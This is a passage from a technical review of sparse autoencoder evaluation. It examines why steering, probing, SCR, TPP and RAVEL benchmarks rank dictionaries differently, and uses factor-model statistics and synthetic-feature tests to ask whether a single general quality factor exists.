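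The study gave each dictionary SAEBench's automated interpretability score and an AxBench steering score, both averaged over 100 randomly chosen latents. Only steering is a downstream task, since measuring interpretability doesn't involve using the dictionary to accomplish anything. The study therefore bears only indirectly on whether downstream tasks agree.

To compare the two rankings, Wang and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of dictionaries. A pair is concordant if both scores favour the same dictionary and discordant if they favour different ones. Without ties,

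$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} - \text{discordant pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The study uses tau-b, a version of tau that corrects for ties. For the two rankings of four dictionaries in the previous section (1, 2, 3, 4 and 3, 2, 4, 1), two of the six pairs are concordant and four are discordant, so tau is −2/6, or −0.33. Spearman's correlation for the same rankings is −0.4. Tau is also easy to interpret, because the share of concordant pairs is (1 + τ)/2.

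| Model and layer | Dictionaries | Tau | Concordant pairs, ignoring ties | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 30 | 0.218 | 61% | 0.098 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, layer 17 | 30 | 0.458 | 73% | 0.0008 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 30 | 0.306 | 65% | 0.017 |

More interpretable dictionaries tended to steer better, but the relationship was weak, especially on Gemma-2-2B. On that model, the more interpretable of two dictionaries would also be the better one for steering about six times out of ten.

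Differences in sparsity may account for part of this, because each of the three groups mixes dictionaries with very different L0. When Wang and colleagues grouped the dictionaries by L0, the average tau fell to 0.165. Tau was 0.54 at an L0 of 50 but −0.22 at 520. However, each L0 group contains dictionaries for all three language models, so 75 of its 105 pairs compare dictionaries for different models. None of the reported values was computed with both the model and L0 held fixed.

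The correlation could also be higher because the study takes the concept for each latent from its description in the interpretability test. A poor description would lower both scores even if the latent itself were good. For example, one latent was described as "terms related to sports, programming, or specific keywords from various contexts". Such a vague description makes it hard to predict when the latent fires and hard for a judge to recognise the concept in a steered answer.

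Noise would have the opposite effect. Each steering score comes from 500 answers, five for each of 100 latents. If one answer in ten succeeded and the successful answers averaged 1.3, the dictionary would score 0.13, with a standard error of about 0.017. Two dictionaries would have to differ by about 0.05 for us to be confident that one steered better. That is more than a third of the average score on Gemma-2-2B, so noise probably determines the order of many pairs. The difference needed is likely even larger, because answers for the same latent tend to succeed or fail together.

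### After selecting latents for their effect

Wang and colleagues then looked for the latents in each dictionary that most affect the model's output. Their measure compares the model's confidence with and without a strong push along the latent's direction, after the prompt "From my experience,". In the setting they used, confidence depends only on the probability of the most likely next token:

$$\Delta C = -\log p_{\text{after}} + \log p_{\text{before}}$$

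If that probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, Δ*C* is −1.39. A large change in either direction makes the latent a candidate for steering. Unlike the output score, Δ*C* doesn't depend on which tokens became more likely.

| Latents used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by Δ*C* | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

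Both kinds of selection raised average steering scores considerably. Wang and colleagues claim that Δ*C* improves on the output score by 52.52%, but the gains calculated from the averages in their table are 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% overall. The results for Δ*C* may also be inflated, because the team tried several subsets of latents for each dictionary, some with only a few, and kept the subset that steered best.

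They then correlated interpretability with the percentage improvement from selection. Tau was −0.140 for Gemma-2-2B, −0.145 for Qwen-2.5-3B and −0.048 for Gemma-2-9B, and none differed significantly from zero. They concluded that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, for the latents that steer best.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because a percentage improvement depends on the starting score. Suppose selection raises an interpretable dictionary from 0.20 to 0.36 and a less interpretable one from 0.10 to 0.20. The interpretable dictionary still steers much better, but its improvement is 80% and the other's is 100%. Interpretability would then have a tau of −1 with percentage improvement and +1 with the new scores. The interpretability scores also describe a random sample of each dictionary's latents, not the selected ones. The result does show that interpretability doesn't predict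 how much a dictionary will gain from selection.

### Steering and other tasks on the same dictionaries

*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) comes closest to directly comparing steering with other downstream tasks. The AbsTopK dictionary keeps the *k* latents with the largest absolute values, so latents can be negative, and a single latent can represent opposite concepts, such as "man" when positive and "woman" when negative.

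Zhu and colleagues steered models toward safer behaviour and tested them on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Higher scores are better, and without steering the models scored 17 to 19.

| Model and layer | JumpReLU | TopK | AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 79.1 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 20 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 79.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 69.5 | 69.8 | 70.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 16 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 71.7 |

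AbsTopK also kept the most general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, in all four cases. On layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, it also led on a set of other tasks, including SCR and unlearning. The best of the three architectures is therefore the same for steering as for those tasks, though any one task would match by chance a third of the time. AbsTopK is also the team's own design, and its lead on HarmBench is as small as 0.4 points. JumpReLU and TopK swap places between the two language models, so the steering results don't consistently rank those two.

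Sparsity may affect steering less than some other tasks. Jørgensen and Hansen found that Gemma Scope dictionaries with high and low L0 steered about equally well. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), neither L0 nor reconstruction error consistently predicted how well 13 Gemma Scope dictionaries balanced safety and usefulness. By contrast, the probing and RAVEL scores that Vafaii and colleagues published for Gemma Scope dictionaries both rise with L0. Steering scores could therefore correlate weakly with probing and RAVEL scores across dictionaries of mixed sparsity, even though the probing and RAVEL scores correlate strongly with each other.

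No 2026 study appears to rank the same dictionaries on steering and on at least one of probing, RAVEL, concept removal or unlearning. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes close, with a table that covers automated interpretability, probing, RAVEL and unlearning, but not steering.

Computing time may be one reason. Wang and colleagues needed about 15 hours on two GPUs to score one Gemma-2-2B dictionary on steering, compared with 54 minutes for six SAEBench measures combined. They correlated steering only with interpretability, but they ran both evaluations on all 90 dictionaries, and their appendix plots the scores for probing, RAVEL and SCR. The data for a much larger comparison between steering and the other tasks may therefore already exist.

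## Why the tasks rank dictionaries differently

The tasks use different parts of a dictionary, select latents in different ways and have different gaps between bad and good scores. Experiments have shown that each of these factors affects scores. But few experiments have varied one factor across many dictionaries, so claims about how much each contributes to the disagreement between rankings are still mostly hypotheses.

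### Encoder and decoder

A latent can fire on the right tokens and still add the wrong direction to the reconstruction. Chanin tested which tasks detect this, using the Gemma Scope dictionary with 16k latents. In one version, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions among the latents, so each latent fired on the same tokens but added another latent's direction. A second version had a random encoder and decoder, with a threshold that kept L0 at about 125, as in the original. Chanin scored each version three times on fewer datasets than usual, so the scores differ somewhat from those in earlier sections.

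| Score | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Probing and automated interpretability use only the latents' values, so a dictionary with shuffled decoder directions scores the same as the original. SCR falls to zero because the evaluator subtracts the chosen latents' decoder directions from the activation, and the shuffled directions have little to do with gender. TPP should fail for the same reason, but its drop of 0.042 is less convincing because the original's score had a standard deviation of 0.029 over the three runs.

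RAVEL's fall is harder to interpret. A score of 0.290 is well below the 0.5 or so that an edit changing nothing would normally get. Because RAVEL leaves out the reconstruction error, the language model has to answer from whatever the shuffled decoder produces. It probably fails even the questions whose answers should stay the same. The low score therefore partly reflects a ruined reconstruction and not only a failure to separate attributes. (In other appendices, Chanin calls RAVEL an encoder-only measure, which this result contradicts.)

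The shuffling test shows that the tasks depend on different parts of a dictionary. This can change the ranking of real dictionaries only if some have better encoders and others have better decoders. Chanin found such a pattern in 35 dictionaries trained on artificial activations with known features. The dictionaries covered five architectures, each at seven L0 values from 15 to 45. As L0 rose, the decoder directions matched the true features equally well or better, but in four of the five architectures, the latents became steadily less accurate at firing only when their feature was present.

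Probing scores followed the decoder match more closely than they followed firing accuracy, even though probing doesn't use the decoder. Chanin attributes this to the fact that the probe can set its own cut-off. A task can therefore depend on the encoder without measuring all of the encoder's important properties.

### One strong latent or complete coverage

Karvonen and colleagues point out that deleting a concept requires nearly all the latents that carry it, while steering may need only a few. This difference could affect how each task ranks dictionaries.

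Suppose 1,000 texts contain a concept and 1,000 don't. In dictionary A, one latent fires on 900 of the texts with the concept, and many narrow latents cover the other 100. In dictionary B, ten latents fire on 100 texts each. None of these latents fires on texts without the concept, and all have the same decoder direction.

A probe on A's main latent classifies 1,900 of the 2,000 texts correctly, compared with 1,100 for a probe on any one of B's latents. If the evaluator then sets ten latents to zero in each dictionary, B loses the concept completely. In A, the evaluator zeroes the main latent, but the narrow latents each fire so rarely that it selects nine latents for related concepts instead. The narrow latents stay active, so the concept survives in 100 texts.

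| Test | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent | 95% correct | 55% correct |
| Setting ten latents to zero | Concept gone from 90% of texts | Concept gone from 100% of texts |
| Steering with one latent | Works | Works equally well |

A resembles a dictionary with absorption, and B resembles one with feature splitting. A is better for monitoring a concept with a single latent, while B is better for deleting the concept.

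The two tasks disagree in this example largely because researchers usually probe with one latent but delete ten or 20. A probe on all ten of B's latents would be 100% correct, while A would stay near 95% unless the probe included the narrow latents, so probing with ten latents would favour B too. If the evaluator deleted only one latent, A would win on removal by 90% to 10%. The number of latents matters less for steering, because a single push in the right direction can be enough however many latents carry the concept.

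On the bat question from Farrell and colleagues, an edit succeeded where deletion failed. This shows the difference for one latent and one question, but it is still a hypothesis that the difference often reverses the order of two trained dictionaries.

### Selection rules and budgets

Each score depends on both the dictionary and the rule for choosing its latents. If a dictionary has a good latent for a concept but the rule misses it, the score will be low. Tasks use different rules and allow different numbers of latents. SAEBench's published settings put no limit on how many latents RAVEL's learned mask may replace, so spreading a concept over many latents may lower a dictionary's score less on RAVEL than on the other tasks.

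In AxBench, changing the rule alone considerably raised the same dictionaries' detection scores. Scores can also depend on technical details of the probe that have nothing to do with the dictionary, such as the batch size used to train it. In Chanin's tests on artificial data, SCR scores had a correlation of 0.79 with the decoder match when the probe trained on batches of 16 examples, but only 0.54 with batches of 64.

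A fixed number of latents is also a smaller share of a wider dictionary. Ten latents are 0.06% of a 16k dictionary but 0.015% of a 65k one. Chanin's scores for two Gemma Scope dictionaries, each averaged over five runs, show how SCR changes with the number of deleted latents.

| Latents deleted | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, 16k latents | 0.132 | 0.215 | 0.287 | 0.363 | 0.410 | 0.347 | 0.302 |
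| SCR, 65k latents | 0.048 | 0.114 | 0.174 | 0.263 | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.351 |

Which of these two dictionaries ranks higher on SCR depends on the number of deletions. The narrower one is clearly better up to 50 deletions, the two are about level at 100, and the wider one leads at 500 by slightly more than scoring noise would explain.

The table also offers evidence about why wide dictionaries tend to do worse on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues saw the decline at many budgets, but at each one they deleted the same number of latents from both widths. Deleting five latents from the 16k dictionary and 20 from the 65k one instead removes the same share of each, and the wider dictionary then leads by 0.263 to 0.215. But the narrower dictionary's best score across all budgets is higher (0.410 versus 0.364), so the budget is probably not the only cause.

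Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting causes the decline. If a wider dictionary divides a concept among more latents, as dictionary B does, deleting a fixed number of latents removes less of that concept. Matryoshka dictionaries keep general concepts in their early latents, which would explain why they avoid the decline. The hypothesis is reasonable, but they didn't test it by counting how many latents carried each concept.

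On artificial data, the budget determined whether SCR and TPP favoured dictionaries whose decoders matched the true features. The table gives Chanin's rank correlations with the decoder match across the 35 trained dictionaries.

| Latents deleted | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |

With 500 deletions, the dictionaries' decoder quality correlated with their TPP ranking at +0.60 and with their SCR ranking at −0.64. The correlation between the SCR and TPP rankings can therefore be at most about +0.23, so the two rankings must differ substantially. However, 500 latents are 12% of these small dictionaries, a far larger share than in SAEBench's 65k-latent dictionaries. The positive TPP correlations may also not reflect dictionary quality, because they were even stronger in tests on features that the dictionaries were too small to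 include.

Deleting too many latents may explain SCR's reversal. In these tests, the unwanted concept consisted of one or two true features. With a perfect dictionary, deleting one or two latents would be enough, and deleting more could damage the information the classifier is supposed to keep. Chanin also scored a perfect dictionary built from the true features. With ten latents deleted, it did worse on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries. This result fits the explanation, but nobody has tested the explanation directly.

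In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that differences between architectures on SCR and TPP stayed consistent across the usual budgets of 5 to 50 deleted latents, but not at 500. Budgets therefore explain disagreement between extreme settings, or between dictionaries of different widths, better than they explain disagreement about architectures at 10 or 20 deletions.

### Random baselines and narrow ranges

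Chanin's random dictionary scored 0.744 on five-latent probing, only 0.114 below the trained one. Among thousands of random latents, some will happen to separate French from other languages fairly well, and the selection rule picks those. Scores can also cluster near the maximum. On the artificial data, nearly every trained dictionary exceeded 0.99 on 16-latent probing for a single feature, although their average decoder match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. When good and bad dictionaries have similar scores, a little seed noise can reorder them, which lowers the correlation with any other task.

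Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of a score depends on what the dictionary learns. They trained ordinary dictionaries alongside three kinds that had to keep some of their initial random values:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the decoder directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns to use them.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).
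- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder directions are random and never change, but the thresholds and the decoder do.

The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK dictionaries with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. Each dictionary was trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for 500 million tokens.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
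| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained dictionaries on probing (0.69 versus 0.72) and on RAVEL (0.73 versus 0.72), but the two results come from different baselines. The Frozen Decoder comes close to the trained dictionary on one-latent probing but does badly on RAVEL, while the Soft-Frozen Decoder equals it on RAVEL but scores lower on probing. The rank correlation between one-latent probing and RAVEL over the four rows is exactly 0, and the JumpReLU dictionaries repeat both rankings. Four rows are too few for the correlation to mean much, but the two decoder baselines differ by 0.174 on RAVEL, which is much larger than the variation between seeds.

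Across two architectures, two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained dictionary was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL, so "match" is also too strong for the results as a whole. Some of the remaining differences may be real but too small to detect with three seeds per dictionary.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder starts from random directions but can still learn partial matches to the language model's features. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of length 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. It can therefore reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a feature, compared with about 0.02 typically for two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting direction has almost no chance of having a cosine similarity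 of 0.8 or more with a given feature, which rules out a close match but still allows a useful partial one.

Their results with tighter limits are consistent with the learned component accounting for much of the performance on RAVEL. The last column shows the Frozen Decoder with the same kind of random start, which differs from the version in the previous table.

| Minimum similarity to the start | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 (frozen) |
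|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.728 | 0.712 | 0.681 | 0.562 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.659 | 0.639 | 0.637 | 0.669 |

RAVEL scores fall as the decoder has less freedom to learn, while probing scores barely change. This supports the conclusion from the shuffling test, and here the encoders were trained to fit their decoders, unlike the shuffled dictionary's encoder. That training explains why RAVEL fell only to about 0.56 here but to 0.29 after shuffling.

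The same experiments show how narrow the score ranges are. The one-latent probing score rises by 0.083 from the Frozen Encoder to the fully trained dictionary, little more than twice Chanin's threshold for seed noise on that test (0.035). RAVEL separates the dictionaries well at layer 12, but at layer 19 every BatchTopK dictionary scored between 0.491 and 0.512, close to what an edit that changes nothing would get. RAVEL rankings at layer 19 would therefore probably be unstable.

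Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of current evaluation, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders. There seems to be no published reply. The closest result to a counterexample is Chanin's, in which an entirely random dictionary scored below the trained one on all six measures. A related 2026 paper, *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, also uses random dictionaries as a reference, but for measuring how similar decoders from different training seeds are. When training used too little compute, that similarity could stay within 1.5% of the random reference even though reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving.

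### Shared datasets and probes

The causes described so far would mostly make tasks disagree, but tasks that share data could agree for reasons unrelated to a dictionary's overall quality. SCR and TPP both take all their texts from Bias in Bios and Amazon Reviews, two of the five datasets in the original probing test. Five of TPP's ten classes (architect, attorney, electronics, toys and games, and industrial and scientific products) also appear in SCR's pairs.

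The overlap probably matters most for probing and TPP, since latents that track professions and product categories raise scores on both. A dictionary that represents professions cleanly can do well on both tasks, whatever its other latents are like. SCR uses professions differently, because it deletes latents for gender or sentiment.

These tasks also examine very few latents. One-latent probing over 35 tasks uses at most 35, or 0.05% of a 65k dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures based on labelled concepts cover only a fraction of each dictionary, and they attribute some of the noise to the small number of concepts. When tasks share concepts, they may also share some of that noise. For example, a training seed that happens to produce a good latent for attorneys could raise several scores at once.

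SCR and TPP also train their probes with the same batch size, learning rate and penalty, so poor settings could distort both rankings in similar ways. This is plausible because batch size affects SCR, but nobody seems to have measured how much of the agreement between tasks comes from shared datasets or probes.

The effect, whatever its size, hasn't been enough to make SCR and TPP agree. They favour different sparsity levels even though they share more material than any other pair of tasks. RAVEL uses neither those datasets nor probes, so its agreement with probing would be better evidence of a common quality than TPP's would.

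## What low correlation implies about a general quality factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even ones as different as classics and music. He proposed that one general ability contributed to every subject, alongside narrower abilities that each affected only one. A general quality factor for dictionaries would similarly be a single property that raises scores on all tasks. If it exists, we can calculate how strongly the tasks should correlate.

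### The one-factor model

The model splits each score into three parts:

$$x_{i,t} = \lambda_t\, q_i + s_{i,t} + e_{i,t}$$

Here $x_{i,t}$ is the score of dictionary *i* on task *t*, rescaled so that the scores on each task have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The dictionary's quality $q_i$ also has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across dictionaries. The loading $\lambda_t$ is the correlation between quality and the scores on task *t*. The term $s_{i,t}$ is the effect of anything that suits the dictionary to this task alone, and $e_{i,t}$ is random error.

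To get the correlation between two tasks, multiply their scores for each dictionary and average over the dictionaries. The model assumes that quality, the task-specific parts and the errors are all unrelated to one another, so every product averages to zero except the one that contains quality twice. That leaves

$$r_{12} = \lambda_1 \lambda_2$$

In Spearman's data, the loading was 0.958 for classics and 0.646 for music. The model predicts a correlation of 0.62 between them, and the observed correlation was 0.63.

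If we assume that every measure has the same loading, we can also infer that loading from the average correlations on Chanin's two panels. The last two rows of the table also assume that scores and quality are normally distributed.

| | Cross-architecture panel | Matryoshka panel |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | +0.44 | +0.08 |
| Loading of each measure | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Share of the variation in scores due to quality | 44% | 8% |
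| Chance that one measure picks the better of two dictionaries | 73% | 59% |
| Chance that two measures pick the same dictionary | 65% | 53% |

On the Matryoshka panel, a single measure would pick the better dictionary only slightly more often than a coin toss.

The assumption of equal loadings is convenient but probably wrong. Six measures with loadings of 0.9 and eleven with loadings of zero would have an average correlation of +0.09, close to the +0.08 average for the Matryoshka panel's 17 measures. The audit shows some clustering of this kind. Four of the basic measures (three of reconstruction and one of the share of latents that ever fire) put the Matryoshka variants in exactly the same order in all three seeds. If all four are among the 17, as their stable rankings suggest, their perfect agreement accounts for about half of the +0.08, and the other 130 pairs average only about +0.04.

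The drop from +0.44 to +0.08 is weaker evidence against a general factor than it may seem, because a task's loading also depends on which dictionaries are compared. Height predicts success at basketball well in the general population but much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall. Similarly, a task can track quality across very different dictionaries but fail to distinguish similar ones.

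Suppose quality accounts for 44% of the variation on the cross-architecture panel and everything else varies equally on both panels. If the Matryoshka variants differed in quality by a third as much as the cross-architecture dictionaries, the correlation would fall to 0.08. That is plausible for four variants that differ in one training setting, so a single general factor could produce both averages. However, the task-specific parts would probably also vary less among similar dictionaries, which would make the drop smaller.

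### Correcting for unreliable rankings

Random error lowers correlations too. Spearman suspected that this was why Francis Galton, who had looked for links between different measures of ability, found so few. He worked out how to estimate the correlation that two tests would have without error:

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_1 R_2}}$$

*R* is a test's reliability, the correlation between its results on two separate occasions. For dictionaries, we can use the agreement between training seeds on the Matryoshka panel, which was +0.67 for one-latent sae-probes and +0.20 for RAVEL's disentangle score. Even if the two tasks truly agreed perfectly about the four variants, we should expect an observed correlation of only

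$$\sqrt{0.67 \times 0.20} \approx 0.37$$

Noise in task scores can make fairly strong agreement between two tasks look weak. If the scores are noisy enough, an observed correlation of 0.2 could correspond to a true correlation of about 0.55.

The ceiling of 0.37 is very uncertain because each reliability is an average over only three pairs of seeds, with four variants in each ranking. Chanin's breakdown of the variation in scores allows another estimate from the same training runs. For each task, we can compare the variation between variants with the variation between seeds, after subtracting the noise that remains in an average over three seeds. This gives reliabilities of roughly 0.75 for sae-probes and 0.4 for RAVEL, and a ceiling of about 0.5.

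The correction also treats every difference between seeds as noise, but one seed may produce a better dictionary than another. The tasks' correlation within a single seed could then be higher than 0.37, because that ceiling applies only to agreement about which training method is best. To correct a correlation between scores for individual dictionaries, we would need to know how consistently each task ranks the same dictionaries when they are scored again. RAVEL's ranking would probably be much more consistent in that case than it is across seeds.

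For many tasks the correction can't be used. SCR with ten deleted latents has an estimated reliability of −0.20, and multiplying that by the +0.67 for sae-probes puts a negative number under the square root. Small positive reliabilities can also give impossible correlations. If both reliabilities were 0.05, an observed correlation of 0.08 would become 1.6.

If a task has no measurable reliability, its ranking will be nearly unrelated to every other ranking whether or not a general factor exists, so a low correlation isn't evidence against one. This applies to much of the audit. Of the 34 scores on the Matryoshka panel, 27 come from probing, SCR, TPP or RAVEL. For those 27, the correlation between a score's rankings in two different seeds averages only about +0.07. It would be surprising if these tasks agreed with one another much better than that.

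Noise can't easily explain every disagreement, though. In all three seeds, five-latent sae-probes ranked the variant with two nested widths first, while the basic reconstruction measures ranked the variant with one nested width first. A measure that picked winners at random would pick the same variant in all three seeds one time in 16, so the sae-probes result is only suggestive. Still, this kind of disagreement would count against a single factor because it persists when the training is repeated.

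### Why positive correlations don't prove a factor

Even if someone repeated the comparison with many dictionaries and reliable tasks and found that every correlation was positive, there might still be no general factor. Godfrey Thomson raised this objection to Spearman's theory soon after it appeared. He proposed that the mind has a very large number of small, independent abilities and that each test draws on some of them. Two tests correlate because they draw on some of the same abilities, even though no single ability contributes to all tests.

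For dictionaries, the small independent properties might include how well the firing thresholds are set, how few latents are dead, whether the latents for professions are clean, and whether common concepts are split. If task 1 depends equally on $n_1$ of these properties, task 2 on $n_2$, and they share $n_{12}$, the correlation is

$$r_{12} = \frac{n_{12}}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}$$

In Thomson's model, if each task draws at random on 44 of 100 properties, two tasks will share about 19, since 44% of 44 is 19.4, and their correlation will be 19.4/44, or 0.44. If each task draws on eight properties, the average correlation will be 0.08. The model therefore reproduces both of Chanin's averages without a general factor.

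It also passes the test that Spearman devised for his own theory. If correlations are products of loadings, then for any four tasks

$$r_{12}\,r_{34} = r_{13}\,r_{24} = r_{14}\,r_{23}$$

With loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, for example, all three products equal 0.108. If tasks 3 and 4 also share a dataset that raises their correlation from 0.15 to 0.45, the first product becomes 0.324 and the equality fails. The test can detect an extra source of agreement between two tasks, such as the biographies and product reviews that SCR and TPP share. But it can't distinguish Spearman's model from Thomson's, because the equality also holds approximately in Thomson's. If each task depends on a random sample of properties, the expected correlation between two tasks is also a product of two numbers, one for each task.

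Psychologists who applied the test to larger collections of ability tests found that some pairs correlated too strongly for one factor to explain. The test wouldn't be useful on the audit's panels. With four dictionaries, each correlation can only take values 0.2 apart, so the products of correlations would differ through rounding alone.

The two models predict different effects from improving a dictionary. If there is a general factor, a change that increases it should raise scores on every task with a positive loading. On Thomson's model, a change that improves one property raises scores only on tasks that depend on that property, and can lower other scores if it harms a different property. Karvonen's fine-tuning of ReLU dictionaries raised probing and RAVEL scores but lowered SCR, which fits Thomson's model more easily. A general factor could still explain this result if fine-tuning changed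 only the task-specific parts of the scores and left general quality unchanged.

Scores can also share a real common cause that isn't quality. In the scores that Vafaii and colleagues published for 40 Gemma Scope dictionaries, the correlation of +0.96 between probing and RAVEL came almost entirely from sparsity. Researchers often look for a general factor with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between dictionaries. For two scores with a correlation of *r*, this sum accounts for (1 + *r*)/2 of the variation, or 98% here. It would look like a very strong general factor, but it would mainly rank the dictionaries by sparsity (L0).

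Neither the main analysis by Karvonen and colleagues nor Chanin's audit includes a factor analysis or principal component analysis of the scores, although someone else may have run one. Such an analysis would be uninformative on the audit's panels. Four dictionaries can differ along at most three independent dimensions, however many tasks are used to score them, so the first component must account for at least a third of the variation even if all the scores are random.

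### Testing the tasks on known features

With artificial activations, we can measure quality directly and correlate each task with it. Chanin did this with the previous section's 35 dictionaries, using data from *SynthSAEBench*. Each artificial activation has 768 entries and is generated in four steps:

1. Choose which of 16,384 features are present. Common features appear in up to 40% of activations and rare ones in about one in 2,000.
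2. Remove any feature whose parent is absent, and keep at most one child of each parent. About two thirds of the features belong to family trees, in which "dog" might be a child of "animal" and "golden retriever" a child of "dog".
3. Draw a strength for each remaining feature.
4. Multiply each feature's direction by its strength and add up the results, along with a constant offset.

An average activation contains 34 features. The dictionaries have only 4,096 latents because researchers generally assume that a real language model has more features than any dictionary has latents. Chanin treats the 4,096 most common features as the ones a dictionary should learn.

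Two measures compare a dictionary with the truth. The decoder match mentioned earlier is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs each latent with a different feature, choosing the pairs so that the total similarity is as high as possible. It then averages the similarity between the latent's decoder direction $w_j$ and the direction $d_i$ of its feature:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096} \sum_{\text{pairs}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

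A value of 1 means that every latent has exactly the right direction.

The other measure, F1, checks whether latents fire at the right times. Precision is the share of a latent's firings in which its feature is really present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances that the latent catches. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

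Suppose a feature is present in 100 activations, and a latent fires on 150, including 90 of those 100. Its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.9 and its F1 is 0.72. With a higher threshold, the latent might fire on 85 activations, 80 of which contain the feature. F1 would rise to 0.86, but MCC wouldn't change, because the latent's direction would be the same.

Chanin tested sparse probing with 92 yes-or-no tasks. Some test whether a single feature is present. Others use a combination of two or three features, because a human concept may not match any single one. For example, "the letter L" might correspond to a feature for the capital or one for the lower-case letter. The table gives the rank correlation between probing accuracy and each measure of true quality. The last two rows use features too rare for the dictionaries to have learned, so their correlations should be near zero.

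| Target of the probe | MCC, *k* = 1 | MCC, *k* = 4 | MCC, *k* = 16 | F1, *k* = 1 | F1, *k* = 4 | F1, *k* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One common feature | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 | +0.31 | +0.46 | −0.22 |
| Combination of common features | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 | +0.47 | +0.37 | +0.51 |
| Combination of common and rare features | +0.55 | +0.65 | +0.82 | +0.52 | +0.45 | +0.46 |
| One rare feature | +0.01 | +0.23 | +0.19 | −0.35 | −0.58 | −0.37 |
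| Combination of rare features | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 | −0.25 | −0.53 | −0.53 |

At *k* = 16, which Chanin treats as standard for this test, the correlation between probing and MCC ranges from +0.49 to +0.87 when the target includes at least one common feature. The lowest correlation for these targets at any *k* is +0.48. If we define quality as MCC, these correlations are direct estimates of the loadings in the one-factor model. Quality would then account for 24% to 76% of the variation in the probing rankings at *k* = 16.

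By the same reasoning, the previous section's correlations for TPP and SCR are loadings too. TPP's loading is practically zero with ten deleted latents (−0.03), so at that setting it would be almost uncorrelated with every other task even if all the others measured quality perfectly. SCR's loading falls from +0.65 with ten deleted latents to −0.64 with 500. A low average correlation over many settings of SCR and TPP therefore partly reflects those two tests, and doesn't by itself show that dictionaries lack a common quality.

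These correlations are not equally precise. Chanin's charts of the same tests include all 35 dictionaries only for probing at *k* = 16, TPP with ten deletions, and SCR with 10, 50 and 500. The charts for the other settings include 15 dictionaries, and the matching correlations in the table are probably based on 15 too. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.33 with 35 dictionaries and about 0.52 with 15, so the +0.48 for one-latent probing could be due to chance.

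Chanin also changed the artificial data and trained five new dictionaries on each version. The correlation between SCR and MCC was +0.90 when feature strengths varied more, +0.30 when features were half as common and −0.10 when they were 50% more common. Chanin attributes these differences to more than sampling noise, but that claim is hard to support because correlations over only five dictionaries often differ by this much. The correlation for probing at *k* = 16 also varied widely, from 0.00 to +1.00, yet Chanin recommends probing and rejects SCR. The results from the full set of 35 dictionaries deserve more weight.

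Even those results come from artificial data that match the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders. Every feature in the data is a fixed direction, and *SynthSAEBench* acknowledges that some concepts in a real language model may not be. The data also can't be used to check RAVEL or steering, because RAVEL needs a language model that can answer questions and steering needs one that can write.

### Two true measures that disagree

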